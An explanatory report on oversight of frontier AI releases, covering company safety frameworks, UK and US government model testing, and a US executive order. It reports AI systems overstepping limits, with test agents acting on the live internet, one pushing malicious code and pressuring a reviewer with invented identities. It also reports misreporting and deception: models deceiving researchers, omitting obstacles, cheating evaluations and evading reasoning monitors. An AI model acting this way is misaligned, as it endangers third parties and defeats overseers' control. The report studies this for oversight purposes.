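# Government and independent oversight of frontier AI releases

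## What a release gate is and who could hold one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. A release gate is a point at which the release of such a model must wait until someone has reviewed or approved it. For most of the short history of frontier models, the reviewer worked for the company that built the model. Since 2024, governments, outside testers and some of the companies themselves have tried other arrangements: testing agreements, a forced suspension, a voluntary accord, audit laws, and bills that would let a government block a release outright. These arrangements give people outside the company very different amounts of power, and calling them all "oversight" causes much confusion.

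### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, a stage called pre-training, and then trains it further on tasks, rewarding the attempts that succeed. Once the model works well enough, the company's own staff start using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This internal use can begin long before any customer sees the model. Release is when people outside the company get access. Many companies release a model in stages, first to a small vetted group and later to everyone else.

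OpenAI took its model GPT-6 Astra through all of these steps in the summer of 2026. Before staff could use the model, it had to pass what OpenAI called a blocking alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its makers intend. In September a limited set of organisations got access, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

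An outsider could step in at any of these points. The most obvious is just before public release, because it has a date and the company badly wants to get past it. But a model can do harm earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key role when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, has since proposed a law under which companies would assess risks before they begin training or internal use, and regulators could block either one. An earlier gate catches more, but it also puts the regulator in the middle of a company's research, which is a much bigger demand than inspecting the finished product.

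After release, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

### Testing, auditing, advising, deciding

Testers find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards stop people from misusing it or stop it from acting outside its instructions. Auditors check whether a company's controls exist and work as the company claims. Advisers read the evidence and give an opinion on whether to release the model, and then somebody makes the decision. A tester may find something alarming but have no right to tell anyone outside the company. An auditor may pass a company whose model is dangerous, as long as the staff followed the written steps.

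Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers all four jobs. Company experts test the models and write up the results in a Risk Report every three to six months. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures led to safe outcomes. In some circumstances, outside reviewers read a nearly complete copy of the Risk Report and publish their opinion of it, including any disagreements. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

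The outside opinion is weaker than it sounds. The reviewers normally get the report at about the same time as the board, after the two executives have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. The company also does not write a Risk Report for each release. Review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the report's public version leaves out important information. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the post announcing the policy that none of its models yet required the review, though it was already running pilots.

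### The argument over outside control

The developer knows most about the model and gains most from releasing it, while other people bear a good part of the harm if something goes wrong. Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November 2026, before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even honest people at a company in that position can get a release decision wrong, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and they have a stake in the answer. For example, Claude models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Under self-regulation, the company selling the model makes that judgement.

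A company's own rules can make this worse. If crossing a capability threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a halt, the company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this was one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing its policy. They object that under the new policy Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

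A company that holds back on its own loses ground to companies that don't, and a gate that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. OpenAI said in an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Anthropic similarly states in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whose safety arguments are adequate. Both companies would have to submit to such a gate, which makes their support striking, but a leading company can also benefit from rules that slow its rivals.

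The case against starts from the same ambiguity. If the people who built a model and have full access to it cannot say whether it is dangerous, an official with a few weeks and partial access may well decide on something other than the evidence. More time may not help much. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but its results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Officials also have lopsided incentives of their own, because they will be blamed if a model they approved does damage, but hardly anyone will blame them for the benefits lost when they hold one up.

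A model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who go without it for every week its release is delayed. Delays also matter commercially. In The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, and an American gate would not delay them.

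The objection that should most worry supporters of a gate is that officials could abuse it. An official who can block a release has power over some of the most valuable companies in the world. He could use that power to punish a critic, favour a competitor, or extract a concession unrelated to safety. The threat of a block might be enough, and it would leave little trace. The drafters' good intentions offer no protection, because the power passes to whoever holds the office next.

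These objections are stronger against some of the four jobs than others. Someone who only tests models and publishes the results can't extract concessions by threatening to block a release, and delays the company little if the tests run alongside its own. Officials' lack of knowledge is a reason to be cautious about their decisions, but when it comes to testing, it is more a reason to give the testers better access. So the case for outside scrutiny is stronger than the case for an outside veto. But the race argument, which the companies themselves press hardest, only works if somebody can stop all of them from releasing. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless has little reason to hold back because of a published warning.

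### When only the developer decides

In the baseline arrangement, the developer writes a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and applies it to itself without any outsider having a say. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. Some governments now require companies to have a framework.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, had its hardest test with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack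 on hardened targets when given only a general goal. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one expert-led test, the model broke out of a hardened browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the underlying machine after the browser merely opened a file.

The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, stop certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and keep one large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. On the company's set of attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead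 of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests with production safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI still limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow, and warned ordinary users that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for authorised vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

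That worked as a brake, though it had drawbacks. Yet OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it cited and judged the result. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one request in twelve in that test got past the model itself, though there were further layers of protection behind it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is good enough for a model at the highest danger level the company defines. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested the model, but OpenAI made the final judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm."

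The successor is the stronger example, because OpenAI gave up a launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled it. According to Gangwar's account of that story, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's public description was noticeably milder. It said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers could not try the model to judge how serious the problems were.

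OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. It was the first model the company had released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi reviewed the accompanying safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed all this and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. thezvi credited the company for its candour but doubted that the precautions would be enough when it mattered most. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing doesn't prove anything about motive, but such questions arise about any release decision when the person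 making it also has to watch the competition.

### A rule that its author can rewrite

OpenAI kept to its framework in these cases, but a company can also replace its framework, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's original policy publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. Its main reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that some of the strongest protections in the old policy might be impossible for a single company to achieve.

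In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely saw a broken promise. Williams and Freund came to a more favorable view. The old pledge had an escape clause, which in the first version of the policy covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they thought it better to be honest about that. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

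Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Nobody else has to agree. The policy's changelog shows that by July 2026 it had reached its ninth version in under three years, the fifth that year. Some revisions tightened the policy. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own. The first condition will seldom hold while the leading developers are a few months apart.

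In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on while OpenAI stopped some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, and that he could extend the delay if progress on safety disappointed him, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Scripps News also described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects, and the company would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, so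 the rise is weak evidence about the financial cost of caution.

Anthropic thus paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, which suggests that its decision did not depend on the promise. The pause was also easier than the one OpenAI faced with GPT-6.1 Astra, because Anthropic postponed a model it had not yet trained rather than shelving a finished one. Nothing obliges either company to pause again, and on the same day both asked for rules that would apply to everyone.

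### Seven questions for any gate

When the developer alone decides whether to release a model, it answers nearly all of the following questions itself. Any arrangement that involves another party has to settle them, and the answers matter more than whether the arrangement is called a law, an accord or a partnership.

1. Which models does it cover? A rule that applies only to public releases leaves out internal use, and a rule with a high capability threshold may leave out nearly everything.
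2. What may the reviewer see? Using the model as a customer would is one thing. Testing it with the safeguards switched off, or reading the company's internal records, is another.
3. Who reviews, and who pays them? A reviewer who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be gentle.
4. Who decides? The reviewer may have a veto, or an official may, or the company may remain free to ignore everyone.
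5. What is the default rule, meaning what happens if the review is not finished in time? If the release then goes ahead, a slow reviewer has no power. If it must wait, an understaffed office can block a model without ever deciding to.
6. What is the sanction for going ahead regardless? It might be a fine, the loss of a market, or some bad press.
7. What does the public get to read? Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a polite one.

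## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Britain and the United States each run a government institute that tests frontier models, often before their public release. Developers provide the models under voluntary agreements, which give the testers deep access but no say over whether the models are released.

Both institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British institute, now UK AISI, had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and that April the two governments agreed to test models jointly, according to the archive of AISI posts. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the end of that year the two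 institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What the developers agreed to

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, described the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before their public release and continue testing them afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because the testers want to know what someone could do after getting past a model's refusals.

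The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which should let officials use secret knowledge of weapons and attacks that most private testers lack. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. UK AISI has its own partnerships, including one with Microsoft that it announced the same day.

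The May agreements left every decision about a release with the developer. NIST's announcement gives CAISI no power to delay a release and does not require developers to fix or publish what the testers find. The agency wrote only of "voluntary product improvements". An executive order on early government access to new models followed in June.

The agreements also cover only the companies that sign them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the institutes can test it without asking, though only after release. AISI has tested two such open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. This lag is shorter than Amodei's estimate for Chinese models, and it limits how much time anyone gains by holding back a closed model.

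Companies do make voluntary improvements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI got early access and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work their attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI published this account to show how well the partnership works, so it is not a neutral source, but the flaws were real and its own testers had missed them. A company has good reason to want such flaws found, since repairing them costs little and benefits its customers, but postponing a launch because a government tester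 is worried costs far more.

### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

According to the security consultancy Airbus Protect (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners working on cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. UK AISI, which had tested the model before deployment, published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

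The testers used two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must work its way through. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

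These networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

In May, UK AISI tested a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The model had become markedly better at attacking networks without becoming a new product, a change that a one-time review could miss. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was performing at close to the same level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*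 summarised a comparison in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a little below its April figure.

The tests were also becoming too easy for the newest models. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though UK AISI limited how much text it could process, so those tasks could no longer measure further improvement.

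Published accounts describe the restriction on the model's release as Anthropic's own decision, though the company may have seen the first test results before it announced the model. The second test did not visibly change the release either, since Anthropic still maintained in mid-May that the model was too powerful for general release, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The findings were more clearly useful outside Anthropic. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending themselves, and those organisations can act on a warning whether or not the developer does.

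### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that testing could put outsiders at risk. According to its *Incident Report*, on 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They found that AI agents, models working through long tasks on their own, had spent parts of the previous three days acting against real people and organisations.

UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all, to compare the ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity, and its investigation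 found no resulting real-world harm. It also admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do at full strength. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible within its intended limits. That mistake can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. UK AISI conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough. It also had no monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran.

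The incident shows a risk of expanding outside testing. Testers ask for the most capable model available and run it with protections off, a configuration that no customer gets, so each additional tester adds another place where containment can fail. Companies have no better record. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier the same month, also during a test, and Anthropic disclosed three breaches of its own soon afterwards. The incident is a good reason to set containment standards for anyone who handles these models, including government staff, but a weaker reason to leave all the testing to developers, who run the same risks.

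UK AISI reported the incident to GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped it clean up, and published a full account. It also planned a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. From then on, UK AISI staff would have to justify internet access for each test, monitor tests live, and check that each exercise could be solved in the way they intended.

### GPT-6 Astra, from handover to publication

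UK AISI got the idea for its next test from incidents of this kind. For that test, OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model. The testers could read the model's raw reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers, and they ran it without the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports that limited testing time reduced the depth of UK AISI's analysis. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days. OpenAI's system was also supposed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, but on some long cyber runs up to 80% were missing. UK AISI had intended to use those summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, so their absence also affected how safely it could run them.

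The main exercise tested whether Astra would stay within a simulated security challenge when earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach anything real. Astra attacked software outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, but in only two of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when its reasoning showed that it knew the reply was automated. In a separate exercise, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

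The testers also measured abilities that could help a model avoid supervision. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take people under four minutes. Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results matter because supervisors look for trouble partly by reading a model's written reasoning. UK AISI did not test whether Astra would evade a monitor and did not claim that it would.

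OpenAI received the findings and published a summary in its system card on 3 September, the day of the release. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the rate of completed attacks in that account was 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate is well above the earlier figure of 60 runs in 499, or 12%. UK AISI ran follow-up experiments between the two publications, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs.

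In OpenAI's own test for this sort of behaviour, an imitation of the Hugging Face evaluation, Astra had behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company described it as its most aligned model to date. But UK AISI designed a different temptation and found that Astra gave in more often than its predecessor. Both results can be true, since a model may have learned to behave well in one kind of situation and not in another. Still, a reader who had seen only OpenAI's test would have formed a much more favourable view of Astra, which is a strong argument for letting someone else write some of the tests.

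UK AISI cautioned that Astra might behave better when the targets are real, because it often suspected that it was in a simulation and sometimes noticed the errors that revealed one. But the institute judged it possible, from the transcripts and earlier incidents, that the model would try the same thing outside a simulation.

UK AISI's finding did not visibly change the release. OpenAI attributed the summer's delays to its own cyber evaluations and to the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. It launched Astra with monitoring meant to stop unauthorised actions, which it said grew out of its experience using the model internally. It published UK AISI's finding in the system card and went ahead with the release, as it was entitled to do under a voluntary agreement.

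### A test that fell at once

OpenAI again gave UK AISI access for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the institute had published an unflattering result about the model's predecessor. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer that dislikes a result can end a voluntary arrangement.

UK AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had modern protections and, unlike the earlier ranges, no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical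 successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

These results have substantial caveats. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI security team was responding to the attack. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. The models had no internet access this time. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still urged organisations to reassess their defences, and the NCSC advised them to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably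 out of date.

UK AISI published these findings on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber work, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The reply is partly fair, because a test with safeguards off measures what is at stake if they fail, while the decision to release also depends on how likely they are to fail. But the public learned what the model could do only after it was available to use. If the aim is to let outsiders debate a release before it happens, the findings have to be published sooner.

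### CAISSI's money and independence

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes CAISI as short of both money and leadership. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The computing for a single test can be cheap, as the $168 runs show, but staff are expensive because they have to spend months building each new range and then read what the models did in it. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who looks only at final scores could easily miss this.

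The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The replacement was presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director when it announced the May agreements. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

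CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems operate, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped so suddenly. As late as July it had worked with UK AISI on a published assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found to be behind the leading American models at cyber tasks. That conclusion favoured American companies. CAISSI would have to publish results about American models to show whether it is willing to embarrass a domestic developer.

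Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The AP article gives no example of an altered finding, so the evidence of interference is much weaker than the evidence that reports have stopped appearing.

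Others think the move could help, because an office with a small budget and no permanent director may struggle to get the attention of a trillion-dollar company, and closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more funding. Britain offers some support for this view. The prime minister saw the Zero Energy results before he declared, on 30 November, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. UK AISI published the results the next day, so anyone could compare his statement with the evidence behind it. But CAISSI is moving closer to the White House at a time when its reports are no longer published, and if officials there disliked a result and shelved it, the public would probably never find out.

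## The US framework for early government access to new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to the models most capable of hacking before outside partners get them. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, already had testing agreements with five developers. The order added a time limit, a secret test to decide which models it covers, and a leading role for the security agencies. Before any of this was in place, the government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

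### What section 3 sets up

Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a benchmark and a framework. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

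The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials in the Department of War. Presumably the NSA director also decides whether individual models meet it, though the drafting is unclear. The list of people to consult leaves out the Commerce Department, which is odd because CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has experience testing models.

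Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon or that deceives its supervisors falls outside the scheme unless it is also good at hacking.

The framework is the voluntary part of the executive order. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order never defines trusted partners. It also warns that, because the benchmark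 is classified, developers of models with strong cyber skills will probably have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

Section 3 does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming. It gives them no power to extend the 30 days or stop a release, and a developer can release a model before testing is finished. Its final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

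### When the 30 days run

Summaries of the order differ on which release the 30 days precede. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places them before release to trusted partners. Another law firm's summary, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, mentions only the release of the models, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to release to the public.

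Taft is right. The order allows the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner.

Counting the government's 30 days back from partner release rather than public release affects how long everyone else waits. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October. The government could have it from 1 September, but the public might not get it until November, and the order doesn't limit the time between partner and public release. If the 30 days ended at public release instead, the partners' early access would have to fit within them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for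 the government's 30 days, but a cautious company would also allow for the partner stage. A developer that publishes its weights may have no partner stage, and the order doesn't make clear when the 30 days would begin for such a release.

A draft in May allowed a longer wait of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Lennett called the shelved and signed versions nearly identical, which is true of most of the text, but the difference in the wait matters. Amodei has called even a six-week delay very substantial, and 90 days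 is about twice that.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

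Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the request on Wednesday 24 June. The same day he discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says more bluntly that Lutnick warned the company not to proceed until more agencies had signed off.

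The preview began that Friday with around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was vaguer, describing a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had only sent the government a list.

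The government's main reason was that GPT-5.6 had what Axios' source called "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. They also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which also relayed The Information's reporting.

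OpenAI's own results partly supported this. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI judged the model to be below its "Critical" level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

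The government had not been consistent, however. Earlier that week OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos in ability. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the update met far less political resistance than Anthropic's models had. It may have helped that OpenAI presented the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, but this is hard to know without published criteria.

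OpenAI accepted the limits but argued that they should not become the "long-term default", because they kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman's own objection was narrower. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". His objection has merit, because choosing 20 companies gives them a head start over their competitors and encourages others to lobby for access, whereas testing a model delays every customer equally.

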